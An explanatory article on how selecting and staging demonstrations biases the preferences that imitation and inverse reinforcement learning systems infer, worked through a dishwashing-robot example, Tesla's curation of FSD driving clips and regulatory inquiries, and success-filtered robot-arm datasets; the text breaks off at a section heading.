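# How selecting and staging demonstrations distorts the values AI systems infer from them

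## How a system infers preferences from recorded behaviour

Engineers often find it easier to show a machine a task than to specify it. They record a person doing the task, and a learning system infers from the recording how to act or what the person wanted. The recording is called a demonstration, and the person is the demonstrator. Driving software learns from recorded drives, robot arms learn from people who steer them remotely, and chatbots learn from answers that paid annotators write and rank.

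All of this depends on the recordings fairly representing what people do and want, and for ordinary reasons they don't. Somebody throws out the clips that look bad, attempts that go wrong often never reach the archive, and people scrub harder with a camera over the sink. A system that ignores this will mistake the effects of the editing or the camera for the demonstrators' preferences. One can calculate the size of the error under the usual assumptions about how people choose.

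Suppose a dishwashing robot has to learn from clips that the people in a household record of themselves washing up. Sometimes they wash carefully, soaking, scrubbing and rinsing a plate and then holding it up to the light. At other times they wash quickly, giving the plate one wipe and one rinse before putting it on the rack. The sequence of situations and actions in one clip is a trajectory, written τ.

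### Copying actions and inferring goals

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, divide learning from demonstrations into two main approaches.

Behaviour cloning trains a system to copy the recorded action in each situation. Given a situation, such as a plate in the left hand with dried egg on it, the system learns to give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. Formally, training minimises the average of −log π(a | h), where a is the recorded action, h is the history of observations up to that point, and π is the policy, the rule by which the trained system chooses actions. The method does not require an explanation of why the demonstrator scrubbed the plate. This is much of its appeal, because people can demonstrate things they could never write down; Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example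 of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Its best-known weakness is that training covers only the situations in the recordings. One misplaced grip leads to a situation that no clip contains, the next action is worse, and the errors accumulate.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function R, a numerical score for behaviour, that would explain the recorded actions, and then trains a policy to score well on it. Gammelli and colleagues contrast IRL with cloning using a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy reproduces the expert's right turn at a junction and can fail at junctions where the expert never drove. IRL can infer that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on any street. In the kitchen, cloning trains a robot to move the sponge as the family does, on plates like theirs, while IRL gives it scores for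 cleanliness, time and water that also apply to different items, such as a wok.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward function. If R assigns zero reward to everything, every way of washing up is optimal, including the recorded one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy. IRL methods need some extra assumption to choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour.

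### Learning a skill and learning what people value

Ng and Russell wrote that IRL can be used to acquire a skill from someone who has it, or to find out what reward a person or animal is actually pursuing. These two uses need different data, which is easy to miss because the same clips can be used for both.

A family that wants a robot to wash plates properly has good reason to discard recordings of quick washes. Gammelli and colleagues describe a simple pruning method that ranks the trajectories by total reward, keeps the top k per cent, and clones those. Pruning can also help because demonstrations contain errors and the habits of different operators, as Gao and colleagues note. A policy that averages two sound grips, one by the handle and one by the rim, can produce a grip that doesn't hold. But pruning can go too far, since a clip in which someone nearly drops a plate and catches it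 may be the only one that shows how to recover. A pruned set can still serve the family well as long as they treat it as a guide to careful washing.

A system that learns from the same pruned clips how much the family cares about careful washing will infer a strong preference for it, because careful washing fills the training set. That preference is the one held by whoever pruned the clips, and the family may not share it. This is clear in the top-k recipe, where ranking the clips requires a reward function that somebody has already chosen. The ranking can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues, using the example of a cup-washing robot, point out that successful motions don't establish that the cup is clean. A curator who judges clips by how the washing looks may therefore give a high rank to one that leaves the cup dirty.

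### The path of a recording

The process that leads to an inferred reward starts with what the family does at the sink when nothing is recording. This is usually the behaviour of interest, but by definition no recording of it exists. Once the camera is on, people may change what they do because they know that someone will watch, judge or learn from the clip. This change is a performance effect.

Then the clip has to be saved. If someone breaks a glass, swears and stops the camera, the attempt leaves no usable file, and an archive that loses failed and abandoned attempts this way has survivorship bias. Next, someone curates the stored recordings, deciding which ones enter the training set and how much each one counts. The learning system starts inferring preferences only after this curation.

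Performance effects change what people do, while survivorship and curation change only how much of the recorded behaviour remains. A single retention probability s(τ), the chance that trajectory τ remains in the final dataset, can therefore describe both survivorship and curation. If a clip survives storage with probability 0.8 and the curator then keeps it with probability 0.5, s(τ) is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

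Researchers routinely prune data like this. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, to infer which kinds of road drivers prefer. The researchers cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. That seems sensible for predicting ordinary routes, but a driver who circles the block hoping for a fare also produces a cyclic trip, so the pruning probably removed evidence of what drivers gain by circling. The test trips came from the same pruned pool, as is normal practice, so a good test score could not have revealed the pruning's effect.

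### The noisy-choice model

To put a size on the error, one needs a model of how people choose. The standard one assumes that people lean towards what they value more without reliably picking the best:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)/λ)

Here p(τ) is the probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory τ, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible trajectories gives the probabilities. λ measures how noisy the choices are. The demonstrator almost always takes the highest-reward trajectory when λ is near zero and chooses almost at random when λ is very large. At λ = 1, one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

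Ziebart and colleagues wrote the model without λ, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. They derived it by finding the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrations' average features and is otherwise as random as possible. The model is still commonly used. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states it in the same form, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a version in which demonstrators can have different noise levels as its baseline.

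IRL runs the model backwards and picks the R that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. With plenty of data and a separate score for each trajectory, this comes down to a simple rule, with natural logarithms throughout:

R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) = λ · log( p(τ₁) / p(τ₂) )

If people do one thing twice as often as another, the learner scores the more frequent one 0.69·λ higher. The learner's only evidence is how often each behaviour appears in the recordings, so choosing which recordings to keep changes the scores.

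Some researchers apply the exponential to single actions instead of whole trajectories, which can give different probabilities. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, two of three equally good routes share their first turn. The trajectory version gives each route a probability of one third, while the action version gives one half to the route with a different first turn and one quarter to each of the others. The result that follows is exact for the trajectory version.

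### What a learner recovers from selected recordings

Take a deterministic setting, in which the same actions always lead to the same outcome (when chance also decides how an attempt turns out, dropping failures causes a further error). Demonstrators produce τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)/λ), and each recording of τ stays in the data with probability s(τ). The share of τ among the kept recordings, q(τ), is then proportional to the product:

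q(τ) ∝ s(τ) · exp(R(τ)/λ)

Any positive s equals exp(log s), so it can move into the exponent:

q(τ) ∝ exp( [R(τ) + λ·log s(τ)] / λ )

This is the noisy-choice model again, with R + λ·log s in the place of R. A learner that knows nothing of the selection fits the noisy-choice model to the kept recordings and recovers

R(τ) + λ·log s(τ) + constant

The constant is harmless because adding the same amount to every trajectory changes no choice. Discarding recordings at random is harmless for the same reason, since every trajectory then has the same s and log s is another constant. Only the ratios between values of s matter, so keeping 9% of one kind of recording and 3% of another misleads a learner exactly as much as keeping 90% and 30%.

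Now suppose that recording adds a motive g(τ), such as the wish to look thorough. Demonstrators choose as if their reward were R + g, and the same steps give

R(τ) + g(τ) + λ·log s(τ) + constant

Adding a motive to the reward is an established way to model people who know that a machine is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a teaching demonstrator as someone who maximises the task reward plus a bonus, corresponding to g, for each step that raises a robot's confidence in the true reward.

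The noise level λ multiplies only the selection term, so a single curation rule inflates the apparent preferences of erratic people more than those of steady people, even if the learner has everyone's λ right. If the learner has λ wrong, the whole expression is scaled by a single factor and the ranking of trajectories doesn't change. This fits a theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) about the action-by-action version of the model, which shows that it still ranks policies correctly when the noise level is wrong, but that this isn't guaranteed under any other mistake about how the behaviour came about. Overlooking a camera motive or uneven retention would be one of those other mistakes.

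Survey researchers know the effect of selection from sampling people according to what they chose. *Sampling*, a set of lecture slides on choice modelling by Bierlaire, works through an invented population of a million people who either stay in a pension plan or switch to another. When the sample includes switchers at twice the rate of stayers, the estimated constant for switching rises from −1.10 to −0.41, a shift of ln 2, or about 0.69. The estimated effect of a penalty for switching is still correct, at −0.64, because this model has a constant that can absorb the whole error.

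### The numbers for the dishes

If λ = 1 and the family values careful and quick washing equally, about 500 of 1,000 recorded washes will be careful and 500 quick. The curator thinks the careful ones make better training material, and keeps 90% of them but only 30% of the quick ones. That leaves 450 careful clips and 150 quick ones, a ratio of 3 to 1, so the learner infers a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, when the true gap is zero.

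If being recorded gives the family an extra motive, worth 0.5, to wash carefully, they wash carefully about 1.65 times as often as quickly when recording. Of 1,000 recorded washes, 622 are then careful and 378 quick before the curator starts.

| | Careful clips kept | Quick clips kept | Ratio | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, no camera motive | 500 | 500 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
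| Selection only | 450 | 150 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| Selection and camera motive | 560 | 113 | 4.9 to 1 | 1.60 |

The effect on the robot depends on the method. With selection only, a cloned policy that reproduces the proportions in its data washes carefully three times out of four, although the family does so only half the time. A robot that maximises the inferred reward washes carefully every time. If the reward function subtracts 0.1 for each minute the family waits for plates, this robot will let them wait up to eleven extra minutes for a careful wash that nobody prefers, or up to sixteen with the camera motive included.

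A million recordings made under the same rules would give the same ratio and only make the learner more certain of it. The kept clips also contain no sign that something is wrong, because a family for whom careful washing really is worth 1.60 more, filmed without its knowledge and with every clip kept, would produce the same split of 83% to 17%. Telling the two families apart requires knowing about the camera and the curator from some other source.

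### Where the result stops holding

The derivation gives every trajectory its own score, but real reward functions usually use only a few features. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 to describe a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Fitting such a function means adjusting the weights until the model's average features match those of the kept recordings, so only the part of the error that the features can express affects the weights. If the curator rejects clips for bad lighting, and lighting is unrelated to how people washed, the average scrubbing time stays the same and the weights are still correct. But if the light is bad mostly in the evening, when people wash quickly, rejecting those clips raises the average scrubbing time, and some of the error enters the weights.

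Selection can also distort the inferred values of styles the curator didn't favour. Suppose three styles involve zero, one and two minutes of scrubbing, all equally valued, and the curator keeps 30% of the first two and 90% of the last. The kept clips average 1.4 minutes of scrubbing. A learner whose only feature is scrubbing time then fits a reward of about 0.64 per minute. This puts the middle style 0.64 ahead of the quickest, although the curator treated the two alike. It puts the longest 1.28 ahead of the quickest, whereas the selection term alone would put it 1.10 ahead.

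People also don't follow the noisy-choice model very closely. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that always assumed noisy choice. Wrongly assuming noisy choice harmed inference far more than the biases did. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likewise finds that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. So R + g + λ·log s describes a favourable case, where the learner is right about everything except the recording process. With real people, the learner will make other errors too, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

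Behaviour that the curator removes entirely is the hardest case. If the curator keeps no quick washes, s is zero and log s goes to minus infinity. A learner with a free score for quick washing can always improve the fit by lowering that score further. In practice, a prior assumption or a small set of features limits how far the score falls, but that limit reflects those modelling choices and gives no information about the family.

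Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied a similar error, in which a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, the person considered only routes that end at a goal, so they demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot assumed the person had rejected a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, and its estimate of the reward was badly wrong. In the most extreme cases, the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

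A learner that finds no quick washes in its data will also wrongly infer that the family dislikes them if it assumes that the family could have shown some and chose not to. Removing quick washing from the list of options prevents this error but leaves the learner with no information about quick washing. Reweighting the kept clips can't supply any, because none of them shows a quick wash.

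## Tesla's selection of good driving clips

Tesla trains its driving software on video from its customers' cars and selects clips based on how well the driver drove. The household curator selected dishwashing clips in the same way, but Tesla's selection is easier to justify because few people want a car that drives the way people usually do.

### From written rules to copied driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and remains legally responsible. Up to version 11, FSD relied heavily on rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) summarises a drive with version 12 that Musk live-streamed in August 2023. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had almost none of it. The new version had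 no line of code for stopping at stop signs or defining a roundabout.

Tesla had trained a neural network to imitate drivers instead. Isaacson (2023), in *AI for cars*, an extract from a biography of Musk, describes a system that learned by processing billions of frames of video of human driving. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on it, told Isaacson that the network "learns from millions of examples of what humans have done", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months*. This is behaviour cloning. The network had processed 10 million clips by early 2023, and the team found that it needed at least a million to work well. (Some versions of the extract have 10 million frames. At 36 frames a second, the camera rate in Kothari's article, that would be only 77 hours of video, so "clips" is more likely.)

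An engineer writing driving rules would have to anticipate obstacles such as a fallen rubbish bin, whereas a network that copies people can learn from clips of drivers going round them. According to Teslarati, Shroff showed Musk a demonstration in which the car steered round rubbish bins, debris and upturned traffic cones, and the network could break some rules when that was necessary to avoid an obstacle.

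The people in these clips were on ordinary trips, so the performance effect is probably much smaller than for a family filming itself at the sink. But Tesla curated the clips heavily. The forum thread *Cars that learn from humans* reproduces a passage in which Isaacson asks whether the network would merely be as good as the average driver. Shroff says no, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Annotators, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Tesla trained the network on the clips that met Musk's standard of what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

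### Stop signs

During the live stream the car slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, was in the car and said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. The 0.5% figure comes from a spoken remark, and it must depend on how strictly Tesla defines a stop, such as whether a car creeping at half a mile an hour counts. But drivers do commonly roll through stop signs at suburban junctions.

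A faithful copy of these drivers would roll through 199 stop signs out of 200. To change this through the training data, Tesla has to drop rolling clips or make full stops count for more. Suppose each full stop counts w times and each rolling stop once. Full stops make up half the total weight when

w × 0.005 = 1 × 0.995

which gives w = 199. Keeping every full stop and only one in 199 rolling stops produces the same proportions.

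If full stops carry half the total weight, a policy that reproduces the proportions in its data would still roll through stop signs illegally half the time. For the policy to stop fully 95% of the time, each full stop would have to count 3,781 times, and for 99%, 19,701 times. Weights this large make the training depend on very few clips. A million stop-sign clips include 5,000 full stops, and at a weight of 199 those 5,000 matter as much as the other 995,000 together. The weighted set is then about as informative as 19,900 equally weighted clips, by the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw². If many of the 5,000 drivers stopped because they had seen a police car, the weighting also multiplies the influence of those police-prompted stops by 199.

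There is a further difficulty, which the simple sum hides. People who stop fully probably do it more often when there is cross traffic. Behaviour cloning learns what to do in each situation, so a single weight for all full stops has different effects at busy and empty junctions. Here is an invented example that keeps the overall rate at 0.5%:

| Junction | Share of approaches | Drivers who stop fully | Copy that stops fully, at weight 199 |
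|---|---|---|---|
| Cross traffic | 20% | 2.1% | 81% |
| Empty | 80% | 0.1% | 17% |
| All | 100% | 0.5% | 29% |

Full stops make up exactly half of the weighted training data, but the car stops fully at fewer than a third of the stop signs it reaches. To make it stop fully half the time everywhere, the curator would have to multiply the weight of full stops by about 47 at junctions with cross traffic and by 999 at empty ones. Choosing those weights requires knowing in advance which circumstances matter, which is part of the work that copying people was supposed to save.

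The weighting would also mislead anyone who used the clips to find out what drivers want. Under the noisy-choice model with λ = 1, the value inferred from the raw clips is ln 199, or about 5.3, higher for rolling than for stopping. By the retention formula, a weight of 199 adds 5.3 to the inferred value of stopping, so the learner infers that drivers have no preference. Tesla can still be happy with the resulting car, even though the drivers in the clips preferred rolling.

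### The rolling stop that engineers programmed

It would be easy to connect all this with Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops, and to conclude that the cars had picked up a bad habit from their owners. The dates rule that out for version 12, and the recalled behaviour was a deliberate feature anyway. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a software release of 20 October 2020 introduced a function called "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way-stop junction at up to 5.6 mph without halting, provided that:

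- the function was on in the car's FSD settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature and decided on 20 January to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla removed the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from it.

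Someone at Tesla had decided that the cars could roll through stop signs and had written down when, which made the behaviour easy for a regulator to discuss and easy to switch off. A network that has learned to roll from video has no such list of conditions, so Tesla has to change the training data or add a constraint on top. A bystander who sees a Tesla roll past at 4 mph can't tell whether the behaviour was programmed or learned.

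The recall may also explain why regulators were insisting on full stops by the time of the live stream. According to Teslarati's summary of Isaacson's account, a federal study was still examining in 2023 whether self-driving cars should be allowed to creep at stop signs as people do.

### The law, habit and the five-star driver

An annotator could grade a clip by the law, by what most drivers do, or by Musk's standard of a five-star Uber driver. On most stretches of road, the choice of standard makes no difference. But at an empty junction with a stop sign, the law requires a full stop, most drivers roll through, and the Uber standard is ambiguous. A passenger who is late for a train may well give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through, while a nervous passenger may not. Uber's driver ratings also come from passengers, so a cyclist whom the driver passed too closely can't lower them.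 Musk presumably meant someone smooth and careful, but annotators have to turn the phrase into grades for an enormous number of clips, and the car learns from their interpretation.

Tesla's main measure of progress has a similar problem. Tesla North reports that Musk wanted every meeting on the project to open with the latest figure for miles per intervention, the distance the car travels before the person in the driver's seat takes over. People take over when the car does something they dislike. A driver who always rolls through stop signs has little reason to intervene when the car does it too, so the figure can improve while the car breaks the law more often.

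There are still good reasons not to train on everything. If Elluswamy's figure is roughly right, average driving breaks the law at almost every stop sign. Footage from millions of ordinary trips must also include many drivers who were tired, late or looking at their phones, and passengers wouldn't want to be driven by them. Musk said during the live stream that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve driving, which is plausible for a system that copies what it sees. Requiring strict legality would also cause problems, because a car that never crosses a painted line may be stuck behind the fallen bin for hours.

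So someone has to choose whether the car should copy what people do or what they would endorse, and the same choice arises for other machines. The five-star standard deserves criticism for leaving that choice to how annotators interpret a manager's phrase. A curator who wanted a lawful car could at least write down which laws the clips must respect and where exceptions apply, much as Tesla's engineers once did for rolling stops.

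### What annotators have described

Some public information about Tesla's working standards comes from its annotators. In a September 2024 Business Insider investigation, which Quartz quotes at length, seven current and former workers said that Tesla at times took a relaxed view of the rules of the road. Some said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs, which meant they would not train the system to obey them. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality" and thought the aim was a car that drove like a human. Business Insider interviewed 17 workers in all, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. Neither Quartz nor InsideEVs reports a response from Tesla.

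If the accounts are right, the instruction would have worked differently from discarding clips. The clip of a driver waiting at a red light can stay in the training set, but without a label on the sign, the driver appears to be waiting for no reason. A network that learns directly from video might still connect the sign with the waiting, but it would have to do so without the annotators' labels, and clips of drivers who ignored the sign would weaken the connection.

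Business Insider had also reported that July, according to InsideEVs, that workers were told to prioritize flaws experienced by Musk and by people who post videos of their hands-free drives. The curation therefore depends on who was in the car, and a fault may wait longer for a fix on a back road in Ohio than on one of Musk's regular routes. The drives most likely to appear online are also the ones Tesla has worked on hardest, so people who judge FSD by those videos will probably overrate it.

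Reuters published a longer investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy in May 2026, based partly on interviews with nine former annotators and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Four former employees described much the same priorities and said managers often started projects because of news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down.

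Speeding got less attention. Five of the employees said clips of FSD regularly showed it, and that engineers and others higher up treated it as a low-priority problem. After Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max", one said, annotators regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph. Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters relied on the workers' descriptions and did not review the videos. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

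The software was driving in these clips, so they aren't demonstrations like the Buffalo videos. But deciding which of the software's mistakes to correct is also curation, and mistakes that nobody corrects are likely to persist. It's hard to say how much of the speeding came about this way. Tesla offered "Mad Max" on purpose, so at least some of the speeding looks like a product decision that has little to do with which clips anyone kept.

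The annotators' accounts are good evidence of the instructions they received, but much weaker evidence of how often the car goes wrong. Seven told Reuters they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, and one said, "We have all seen it fail." But finding failures is a large part of their job, and Reuters notes that they see only the clips they are assigned. They could all have seen FSD fail even if it fails very rarely.

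Public demonstrations mislead in the opposite direction. Tesla unveiled its Cybercab robotaxi at a film studio in October 2024. Two former employees told Reuters that staff had tested the prototypes every night for weeks beforehand and filmed the route, and that annotators had spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings in the video. Workers described similar preparation for the robotaxi launch in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. A smooth ride in either place is evidence of how the cars drive on a route Tesla had rehearsed.

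### Traffic violations and their causes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles and lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla issued an FSD update that week and did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

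Some of the cars that went through red lights appear to have come to a complete stop first. One possible explanation is that the network learned too broadly from clips of drivers turning right on red. This is legal after a stop in most of the United States, so the clips must contain many cars that stop at a red light and move off before it changes. The cars may also have misread the signal, taken the next lane's light for their own, or had a wrong map. Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This suggests that something about the place mattered, but it's unclear what.

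To find out whether clip selection caused the violations, Tesla would have to retrain the network on a different selection, change nothing else and count the violations. Nobody outside the company can do this, because it requires the original pool of clips, the grades, the weights and the network itself. An outsider could usefully measure how often the cars stop at particular signs, but the same rate could result from the clips, a constraint added afterwards or a fault in the cameras' view of the sign. It is also unclear from outside whether Tesla still selects clips by the five-star standard of 2023.

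The federal inquiry may not answer the question either. By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, and it sent Tesla eleven requests in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked for the causes of the violations, every relevant software change, and how the system resolves conflicts between its map and its cameras. It did not ask specifically for the training clips or the standards annotators used to grade them, although its definition of the system includes "data". Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. The inquiry was still at the preliminary stage at the start of September 2026, and there had been no recall, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina.

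Crash records don't fill the gap. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of such crashes as confidential business information (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They added that a crash bad enough to destroy the car's communications equipment sends no data to Tesla's automated reporting system. This survivorship bias removes some of the worst crashes from the safety evidence. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) again raised the question of how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

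*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on but don't show whether it was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, so the crash can't count as evidence about what FSD learned from drivers at stop signs.

In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones, and it has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the evidence so far is three videos and four incidents without a crash, in a fleet that NHTSA puts at about 1,000 vehicles. This is consistent with the annotators' accounts of speeding as a low priority, but equally consistent with a badly chosen speed setting or with cars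 that fail to notice when a school zone is active.

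## Robot-arm datasets filtered for success and smoothness

Only Tesla can test how its driving network changes when retrained on different clips, but researchers routinely run this kind of experiment with robot arms because many of the recordings are public. They train one policy on every demonstration and another on a filtered set, then compare how often each completes the task. Filtering often raises the completion rate a lot. But it also removes methods that people chose and that worked for them, and the researchers rarely examine how that affects a system's inferences about what those people wanted.

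### What the datasets keep

Most demonstrations for robot arms come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely with, for instance, a virtual-reality controller or a 3D mouse. The operator repeats a task, such as lifting a cube, many times from different starting positions. Some attempts fail because the grip slips or the arm hits something. According to *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), researchers typically discard these failures as noise. They may then score the remaining clips for quality and drop the worst.

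Much of the research on filtering uses robomimic, a public dataset released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). According to *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), its multi-human sets have 300 demonstrations per task from six operators of differing skill, with labels that grade the demonstrations as better, okay or worse. Robomimic also has a set of 100 successes and 100 failures at moving a can into a bin, which *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) used to test a filter. Because robomimic includes poor demonstrations and labels them, it is unusually useful for studying what a filter does.

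Later collections aimed for scale and variety. *DROID* (2024) gathered 76,000 trajectories over 12 months in 52 buildings, totaling 350 hours, or about 17 seconds per trajectory. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pooled more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, in a project involving 21 institutions. The contents of such a pool depend on the rules each laboratory followed when it saved its clips. The retention probability can't be calculated from the number of saved trajectories alone, however large, because the calculation also requires the number of attempts.

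Filtering can remove most of a dataset. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) cites an earlier project, SayCan, that recorded 276,000 attempts by robots acting on their own and kept 12,000, about 4%, after success filtering and human review.

Park and colleagues kept their failures, so for their data one can calculate what a success filter would have done. Their operators plugged chargers into simulated power strips. With two sockets they succeeded in 137 of 180 attempts, and with three sockets in 95 of 270. Keeping only successes would cut the share of three-socket clips from 60% to 41%. Success also depended on the order in which operators filled the sockets. The researchers had fixed the orders in advance and balanced the numbers, so the operators had no say in them. A learner that saw only the successes would still find some orders more common than others and infer that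 people liked them better. (Some successes are also lucky, which causes a separate error.)

### Why filtering helps

Beginners' demonstrations can be so poor that filtering them looks essential. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot arm to open a microwave. The four who gave their ages were between 79 and 86. Each participant had 30 minutes to practise and then recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations. A general-purpose robot model, fine-tuned on all of one participant's demonstrations, opened the microwave in 15% of trials on average. When the researchers first removed the 40% of demonstrations that scored worst for smoothness, the average rose to 38%. The success rate improved for all five participants, although for two of them the gain was one extra success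 in 20 trials.

Kulkarni and colleagues used a real arm that pushes a block to test whether selecting smooth demonstrations works better than selecting the same number at random. The policy trained on all 200 demonstrations succeeded in 68% of trials. Training on the 100 smoothest, by one of their two scores, raised this to 88%, while random sets of 100 averaged 59%.

They also explain why filtering might work. Suppose training minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. The average error then splits into two parts:

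E‖π(s) − a‖² = E‖π(s) − μ(s)‖² + E[Var(a | s)]

Here s is the situation, a is the recorded action, π(s) is the policy's action, and μ(s) is the average action that demonstrators took in s. Training can shrink only the first term. The second measures how much the demonstrators disagree. Two sound grips on a cup, one by the handle and one by the rim, can therefore average into one that doesn't hold. Dropping the clips that show one of the grips fixes the problem but leaves less data to learn from.

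The formula treats all disagreement as noise. It gives the same result whether an operator grasped the cup by the rim out of clumsiness or because the handle was hot. This matters little if the robot only has to hold the cup, but the disagreement may be the most informative part of the data for a system that infers what operators care about.

The benefit of filtering also varies widely between tasks. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that about 15% of robomimic's mixed-skill demonstrations were enough to teach a policy to lift a cube. But when the task was to place a square nut on a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

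### Filters that learn from the robot's own attempts

A demonstration can succeed and still be a bad one to copy. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start from sets in which every clip is a success and look for the clips that the robot can't reproduce. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy at several stages of its training and record which attempts succeed.
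3. Train small classifiers to predict from the robot's own position readings whether an attempt will succeed, and pick the one that does best on attempts from the final stage.
4. Apply that classifier to the demonstrations, discard those whose average predicted success falls below the average for the robot's attempts, and train a new policy on the rest.

In simulation, this filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points on average. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, the gain was 15 to 40 points. On a fifth task, filling a cup with jelly beans, the robot went from never finishing to finishing 20% of the time. The real-robot results are more persuasive because some of the simulated gain came from removing strategies that the researchers had scripted and mixed in.

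When the task was to pick a strawberry from a crowded breakfast platter, Demo-SCORE tended to drop clips in which the operator reached from above instead of from the side. With a marker pen, it dropped clips in which the operator gripped the edge of the cap. Operators had succeeded with these methods on the same robot, but the policy couldn't do so reliably, so how likely a clip was to be kept depended on the policy's skill. If someone inferred preferences from the filtered strawberry clips, people would seem to dislike reaching from above, though an operator may well have done it to avoid touching the other food.

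CUPID, the method from Agia and colleagues, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to success. Its score for a demonstration τ is a derivative:

influence(τ) = dJ/dε, at ε = 0

J is the policy's expected outcome, with success worth +1 and failure −1, and ε is a small extra weight on τ during training. Retraining the policy once per demonstration would take far too long, so the researchers approximate the effect of that weight on J. They run the policy 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real arm, and use its gradients to estimate how much more or less likely the extra weight would have made the actions in each run. They then add the effects for successful runs and subtract those for failed ones. A demonstration that pushes the policy towards failed runs gets a negative score, and the curator drops the demonstrations with the lowest scores.

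### The recycling bin

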